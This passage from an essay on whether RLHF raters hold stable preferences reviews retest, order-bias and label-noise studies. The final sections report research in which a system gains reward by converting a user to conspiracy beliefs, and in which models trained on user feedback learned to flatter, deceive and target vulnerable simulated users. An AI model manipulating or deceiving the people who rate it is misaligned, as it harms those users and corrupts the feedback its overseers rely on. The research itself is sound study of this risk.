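None of this shows that people had no preference when they chose. The page displayed only one reply, without its letter, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had judged better to notice the swap. Someone could have preferred A for good reasons and still accepted B a moment later. The preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. Wu did not ask anyone to repeat a comparison, so the study did not test whether a false belief about the first choice would change the second, as it did in the experiment with faces. In ordinary rating work, nobody swaps the answers. The label records what the rater clicked, and her failure to notice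 a later swap would not make that label wrong.

### Comparisons repeated after three days

The 68 per cent agreement that the noise, mixture and sampling models can all reproduce comes from a true retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves. For each question they compared two new answers, one written with access to some of these facts and one without, and rated one as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier ratings hidden.

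The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). Agreement was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) where they had first said "slightly better". Every account predicts a difference in this direction. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, and they may not be independent because they came from only ten people.

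The figure for slight preferences is close to 50 per cent, but the rate expected by chance may be lower. In the main study, people called 18 per cent of pairs about the same. If they had that option again on the repeat, a person answering at random would choose her earlier side only about 41 per cent of the time. Some of the 24 disagreements may then also be changes to a tie rather than reversals.

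Twelve of the 46 "much better" verdicts did not recur, which is more surprising because the participants should have had plenty to base a preference on. They were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked the pairs that differed most in how they used personal facts. The job-choice experiments suggest one explanation, that choosing temporarily strengthens a slight preference. People's needs may also have changed in three days. Someone who wanted detailed advice before a job interview may prefer the short version after the interview.

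### Steadier judgments of similarity

Raters gave much steadier answers when asked how similar two AI responses were. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5, first overall, then in meaning and form. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The second rating matched the first in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and it never differed by more than one point.

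Staying within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. Two ratings picked at random, with all five points equally likely, would be that close 52 per cent of the time, and ratings by different raters in the study were that close about 80 per cent of the time. Still, raters stayed within one point of their own earlier answers in 24 cases out of 24 on each of the three ratings, which is far better than either figure. The raters agreed with one another least about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. But they were at least as consistent with themselves about meaning as about form, so each probably had her own fairly steady way of judging it.

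The raters' consistency does not carry over to preferences between outputs. A person can judge whether two texts make the same points by comparing them, without deciding how much warmth to give up for brevity. The study does show that unfamiliar AI text doesn't by itself make people's answers unstable; the kind of question also matters.

### Changing the method, the instructions or the medium

Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM raters two years later. Each had written a short statement in 2023 about how an AI should behave. When they saw their statements again, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47 per cent edited them. This is a weak retest, because people often endorse an answer they are told is theirs, as the Swedish voters did when they accepted altered versions of their political positions. Asking the raters to write a new statement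 before showing them the old one would have been a stronger test.

The same experiment also tested procedure invariance within a single session. After talking with four unlabelled models, people ranked them, scored each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The model they scored highest was also their first-ranked model 68.8 per cent of the time, and the one they would pay most for 72.3 per cent of the time. Agreement was well above the roughly 25 per cent expected by chance, but nearly a third of raters named a different favorite when asked in a different form about the same conversations. The group averages put the four models in the same order by score and by price, which makes a large general reversal like the one with bets unlikely, though smaller biases could remain.

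Rewording the instructions seems to have a modest effect. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten experienced freelancers judge 650 items under several versions of the same instructions, such as asking whether a response is "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend". The raters gave identical judgments 78 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. In an earlier study they cite, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, and in another it fell by about 0.11. These figures compare different raters, so they mix the effect of wording with ordinary disagreement. Many of the questions were also about fairly definite qualities, such as correctness, for which people probably already have a standard.

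Presenting the same words as speech made a bigger difference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM with two replies each. One group of raters read the replies and another heard them in a synthetic voice. With about nine raters averaged in each group, the two groups favored the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

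Error accounts for some of this disagreement. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 would mean that scores depended only on the reply, not the rater. Averaging nine raters' scores raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.81. But these figures are for scores of individual replies, and the difference between two replies to one prompt is harder to measure. When Broukhim and colleagues looked only at prompts with a clearer winner, readers and listeners agreed more often. Using a statistical model, they still found that the medium changed preferences for particular prompts, but did not shift them in one direction overall.

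Hearing a reply instead of reading it can reasonably affect how people rate it, because a long list may be useful on a page and tedious to hear. The order of the replies is closer to an irrelevant cue. In both groups, people gave slightly higher scores to whichever reply came second, which a biased report could explain but random error could not.

### Repetition with an irrelevant cue

Raters' judgments seem most stable when the question has a fairly definite answer, such as whether two texts make the same points or whether a question about a banker's education is harmful. They seem less stable when raters slightly prefer one of two competent answers, give a reply a numerical score, or judge the harm in an ambiguous request. The existing studies can't show whether these less stable judgments vary because of error or because people form them when asked. The three-day retest kept the conditions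 the same in both sessions, and the comparison of text with audio used different people for each.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, but have not run, a design that would nearly fill the gap. Raters would judge 20 to 30 per cent of the items again after one or two weeks, and would see two wordings of some items in separate sessions. Wu also leaves repeated testing to future work.

A fuller experiment would use outputs on a subject the raters have never judged, such as summaries of an obscure legal dispute. The experimenters would randomly decide which summary each rater sees first, then ask again a week later, keeping the order the same for some raters and reversing it for others. If the order only biases the report, or if raters form a new preference each time, any order effect in the second session should follow that session's order. A preference that raters formed in the first session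 and kept should still show the influence of the first order a week later.

To distinguish biased reports of existing preferences from preferences formed when the question is asked, the experimenters would also need outputs on subjects the raters know well. They would pick familiar and unfamiliar pairs on which raters are equally divided and equally consistent without the order cue. If the cue only biases reports by a constant amount, it should shift both sets of answers about equally. If it shifts the unfamiliar ones much more, the raters probably had less of a preference to report there. A defender of the noise account could still suppose that reports on unfamiliar subjects are easier to bias.

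## What reward learning would learn from raters with no prior preference

Suppose the construction account is right about unfamiliar outputs, so that a rater comparing two summaries of an obscure legal dispute has no preference until she is asked to choose. Her choice still goes into the training data, and the reward model still scores each summary. The gap between the scores could then reflect the considerations that came to raters' minds, the page they answered on, or only chance.

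### What a score could mean

Reward learning does best under the sampling model. If 60 per cent of the considerations in raters' pools favor summary A, and each rater recalls three of them, raters choose A 65 per cent of the time and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.61 points. The gap then reflects the balance of considerations, which is useful to know even if nobody had weighed them before. But the gap also grows the longer raters think. With the same pool, it would be 0.41 if they recalled one consideration each and 1.01 if they recalled nine. So a developer could trust the scores to show which summary is ahead, but not by how much.

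Some evidence suggests that ratings contain this kind of information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM ratings, found stable differences in how much weight raters gave to features of the replies. Raters' requests about length also matched the weight they gave to it. But each person had rated few replies, so estimates of individual raters' weights were hard to reproduce, and personal information only slightly improved predictions of their rankings.

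If raters click at random, the true gap between the two summaries is zero, just as if they thought both equally good. But a reward model trained on such clicks still ranks replies. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after swapping half of the labels at random, which removes all the information in the labels. The models tended to score longer replies higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

Letting raters decline to choose would keep some clicks from raters with no prior preference out of the data. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, human raters picked a winner in only 53 per cent of the comparisons where both replies contained made-up information, while AI judges picked one in 87 per cent.

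### Why more labels do not remove a shared cue

The remaining possibility is that the score reflects the page layout. Suppose A always appears on the left, and this raises its share of choices from 50 to 60 per cent. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that the share is between 57 and 63 per cent. The Bradley–Terry gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and all of it is due to the layout. Collecting 100,000 labels would cut the standard error to 0.15 points but leave the gap at 0.41.

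If 70 per cent of raters really prefer A and everyone clicks the wrong answer at random one time in five, A gets 62 per cent of the labels. The errors shrink the gap in learned reward from 0.85 to 0.49 but leave A ahead, and more labels make its lead more certain. Averaging works here because the errors go in both directions, unlike the effect of the layout, which pushes every rater the same way.

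A shift to 60 per cent is larger than the average effects researchers have found. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1 per cent difference in favor of the response shown second, which would correspond to a gap of about 0.10. Even that may overstate the effect, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. PARIKSHA repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options flipped, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. But both averages presumably include many pairs on which raters had a clear view, and a constant bias has the most effect on raters who are evenly balanced between the options.

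Small shifts can also matter once a developer trains on them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn a shift from 50 to 53 per cent caused by a condition that raters share, and that training another model on the reward model's scores can then make the bias more visible. Replacing people with AI judges does not reliably solve the problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), reversing the order of two summaries flipped the verdict on between 24 and 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random verdicts.

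Randomising the layout completely removes the gap in this example. If half of the raters see A on the left and half see it on the right, they choose it 60 per cent of the time in one layout and 40 per cent in the other, which averages to 50. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of the models on the screen for this reason. The method takes almost no effort and changes the result little when raters do have a preference. Someone who would choose A 73 per cent of the time without the cue chooses it 80 per cent of the time in one layout and 64 per cent in the other, which averages to 72.

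But random positions cannot correct a page that favors one kind of output on either side. For example, a page that hides everything after the first hundred words behind a button may favor short summaries. If the developer varied this too, 60 per cent of raters might choose the short summary with the button and 45 per cent without it. An equal mix of pages would give 52.5 per cent, and a different mix would give a different figure. If raters already have a preference before they see the page, the developer can at least ask which page distorts it less. If they construct one on each page, no mix is correct, although there is a practical case for using the page most like the product.

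### Consistent labels from an arbitrary start

Raters also read guidelines and worked examples before they begin. If coherent arbitrariness extends to this work, two teams could each become consistent and still disagree with each other because one team's first examples favored thorough summaries and the other's favored brief ones. A reward model trained on either team's labels would predict that team's next labels well, so the usual checks would not reveal a problem with either model. To detect the problem, a developer would have to randomly assign raters to two equally sensible sets of examples and see whether the two groups' labels still differed after several hundred pairs.

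The starting point is often deliberate, however. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a 2019 project that gave raters about a hundred comparisons the researchers had made. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Raters guided this way may give consistent labels because they follow the researchers' views, which are arbitrary only if the researchers had no good reason for them.

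### Wrong labels on close pairs

Raters probably construct preferences most often when two outputs are close, so it matters how much harm bad labels on close pairs do. Wu tested this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. Some models had random swaps, while others had swaps only among the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps in score, or only among the 30 per cent with the smallest.

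The table gives results for the smaller of two kinds of model. The flip rate is how often a model's preference differs from that of a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest pairs was almost as harmful as randomizing every label. The same swaps nearly destroyed the signal in the larger model too. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute more than their share to what a reward model learns, but this can't be the whole explanation. In Bradley–Terry training, each label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. That probability is 0.5 for a pair with equal scores, 0.12 for a correct label on a pair two points apart, and 0.88 for a swapped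 label on that same pair. Swapped labels on clear pairs should therefore do considerable damage too.

The swaps were also artificial because they reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters without a preference would choose closer to randomly and reverse about half. A page that favored the worse output in close pairs could cause systematic reversals, but only if it outweighed any leaning the raters had. It is also hard to call the result damage, because Wu measured it against the original labels, and if the raters had no preference on the closest pairs, those labels were not correct to begin with.

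The experiment is more persuasive as evidence that bad labels are easy to miss. Randomly swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy on the test pairs by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The picks of a model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random when scored by the model trained on clean labels, yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. A developer collecting real labels would have even less warning, because the test labels would come from the same raters using the same page.

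### Treating a tendency as a weak preference

One reply is that a reward model doesn't need settled preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, this is a weak preference that a developer can measure and defensibly train on. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, between A and B. But they say the percentage is meaningless if the rater has no view, and misleading if her answers vary with things the model should not learn, such as the order of the outputs.

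Both exceptions are hard to apply using the labels alone, since different processes can produce the same 75 per cent. One rater may choose A three times in four in every context, while another always chooses A when she has time to read and always chooses B when she is in a hurry, which is a quarter of the time. A single score would be the same for both, but a model that took account of the hurry would serve the second rater better than one that always gave her A. To tell the two raters apart, the developer has to vary the context deliberately and record it.

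*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labels that a bias probably influenced. It assumes that people have true preferences that bias can hide. If so, removing the bias should bring the scores closer to those preferences. If raters instead construct their preferences when asked, the reweighting only gives more influence to considerations the developer has not classed as biases. This may still be sensible, since nobody wants a medical assistant to learn from the position of a box on a page, but it rests on a judgment about which influences should count.

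### Ratings as guidance, evidence or votes

Coyne's paper suggests a different reply, because it questions whether ratings are supposed to report tastes at all. It distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, providing evidence about something, and exercising authority over how the system behaves.

In the first role, a rater can do her job without a preference of her own, because she only needs to know what the designers would say. They may overrule her whenever they disagree. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. But designers may have no settled view of an unfamiliar output either. Their raters could then apply the guidelines faithfully and still have to make up the answer.

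Raters' judgments can be evidence about facts or about a community's opinions. A rater who works out on the spot that an answer gives the wrong dose has constructed her judgment, but the dose was wrong before she looked. On factual questions like this, extra raters help if their errors are independent. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a shared cue lowered each rater's accuracy to 45 per cent, the majority's would fall to about 16 per cent, and adding more raters would lower it further. The developer could still discover the problem by checking the judgments against the facts. Raters can provide evidence of a community's opinion only if the community has one, and it may have none about a kind of output that few people have seen.

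The third role fits constructed preferences best. Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature", which settles a question because of who its members are, not because they have found the right answer. These raters don't need a prior opinion about an output, just as jurors don't need one about a case. But they then have to reach their decision fairly, and a decision that depends on page layout is hard to defend to the people it affects. On Coyne's account, the raters must also be a representative or random sample of the public, and the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions. Few paid raters are told that they have this authority.

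Coyne recommends mainly the extension role for questions about a model's tone, the evidence role for medical facts and for what a community finds offensive, and the authority role for whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. If the instructions only ask which output is more "helpful", raters have to guess their role, and they may guess differently. Coyne also warns against selecting raters because they agree with the designers and then presenting the results as the public's judgment, which makes people who never had a real say seem responsible.

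### Helping raters build a preference, or giving them one

If raters are going to construct preferences anyway, developers could help them do it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who wanted survey designers to act as architects of people's preferences, proposed breaking a complicated good into its attributes, having people weigh these against one another, and combining the results. A rater torn between warmth and brevity could similarly give a warm answer two points and subtract one for every extra hundred words. A warm answer that runs 300 words longer than its rival would then lose by one point each time she applied those weights. She could explain the verdict, and change the weights if they gave absurd results in other comparisons.

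Wu likewise suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. Other people could then examine the reasons behind a label. The procedure would take much longer than a click, and the weights raters give their criteria might be as arbitrary as their clicks were. If the first example were a tediously long answer, the rater might decide to penalize length heavily and do so consistently from then on. A fair test would take raters through the same attributes in different orders, with different people guiding them, and check whether they reached similar weights.

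A more direct method is to train raters to choose the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game. Each move of a vehicle subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose one path picks up a coin but leads away from the goal, and the other takes the same number of moves towards the goal without reaching it. The first has the higher score so far, but the second reflects better decisions. Most learning algorithms assume that people compare scores so far, which the paper calls partial return. An alternative is to assume that they compare regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions.

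The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other. Showing the relevant figure beside each path worked for both models (about 40 people per group), as did teaching people to calculate it (ten per group). Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making had smaller effects, and only the effect of the immediate-outcomes question was statistically significant. When people learned a method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired them. The algorithms usually learned better reward functions from the steered choices, although training people in partial return made the results worse in one experiment.

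Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because they had taught participants the values of coins, moves and goals, and could check what the algorithm learned against those values. A rater judging a legal summary hasn't been taught what each feature is worth. If she has no view about how much a missing detail matters, training her to penalize omissions heavily gives her one. If she already had a view, the same training would make her labels a better measure of it, but the labels could be identical in both cases.

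Teaching raters a standard is sometimes acceptable. A developer who wants raters to apply company policy to new cases has to teach them the policy, but their later agreement with it is then no evidence that the public shares it. To see how far the training shaped the raters' own preferences, the developer could ask them some weeks later, outside the task, to choose outputs for their own use.

### Systems that shape the preferences they learn from

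Like pages, guidelines and trainers, the AI system itself can influence raters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making to cover this. In the standard model, a system's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In the extended model, the actions can also change the person's reward function, so the same step can get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it.

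They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive after that, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Using only Bob's initial reward function would prevent this, but if he started out as a believer, the system would work to keep him one, even after he had begun to have doubts.

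Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to a system that optimizes for a person's final judgment, because raters compare outputs after reading them. Such a system can gain by persuading raters through flattery, an air of authority or hidden information. If a rater constructs her preference from what comes to mind, the system can also gain more subtly, by influencing what she thinks of. A short answer that opens by promising not to waste her time makes her think of brevity just before she chooses. She had no prior preference for the answer to distort, but training would still reward the opening line.

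The paper examines eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and finds faults in all of them. Some encourage unwanted influence. The most cautious allows only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in several examples only doing nothing passes. Constructed preferences make it even harder to choose a definition, because several rely on what the person wanted at the start or would have come to want without the system. The person may have no such preference about an output that exists only because the system wrote it, though their broader values may still rule out some influences.

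In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the premise that preferences form through interaction. They argue that the system therefore helps produce the signals it optimizes, and that developers should govern its influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose limiting how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and how much she may later regret the outcome. The limit on regret would not protect Bob, who is content once he has been converted. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how much a system can shift someone's preferences or beliefs, but this requires measuring preferences before and after, and any question used to measure them may help form them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to populations whose norms are changing.

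In experiments, training has produced this kind of influence over simulated users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from such users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses, the result shows what this kind of training rewards, but not how many real people would be taken in.

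In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked either personalised or non-personalised language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. The study did not test whether people's preferences between outputs had changed, but it gives developers who retrain on users' ratings a reason to check. They could give a randomly chosen group early access to a system and later have everyone rate the same unfamiliar outputs. If the early users preferred outputs in the system's style more often than the newcomers did, part of what the next reward model learned would be preferences people had acquired by using a system trained with the last one.
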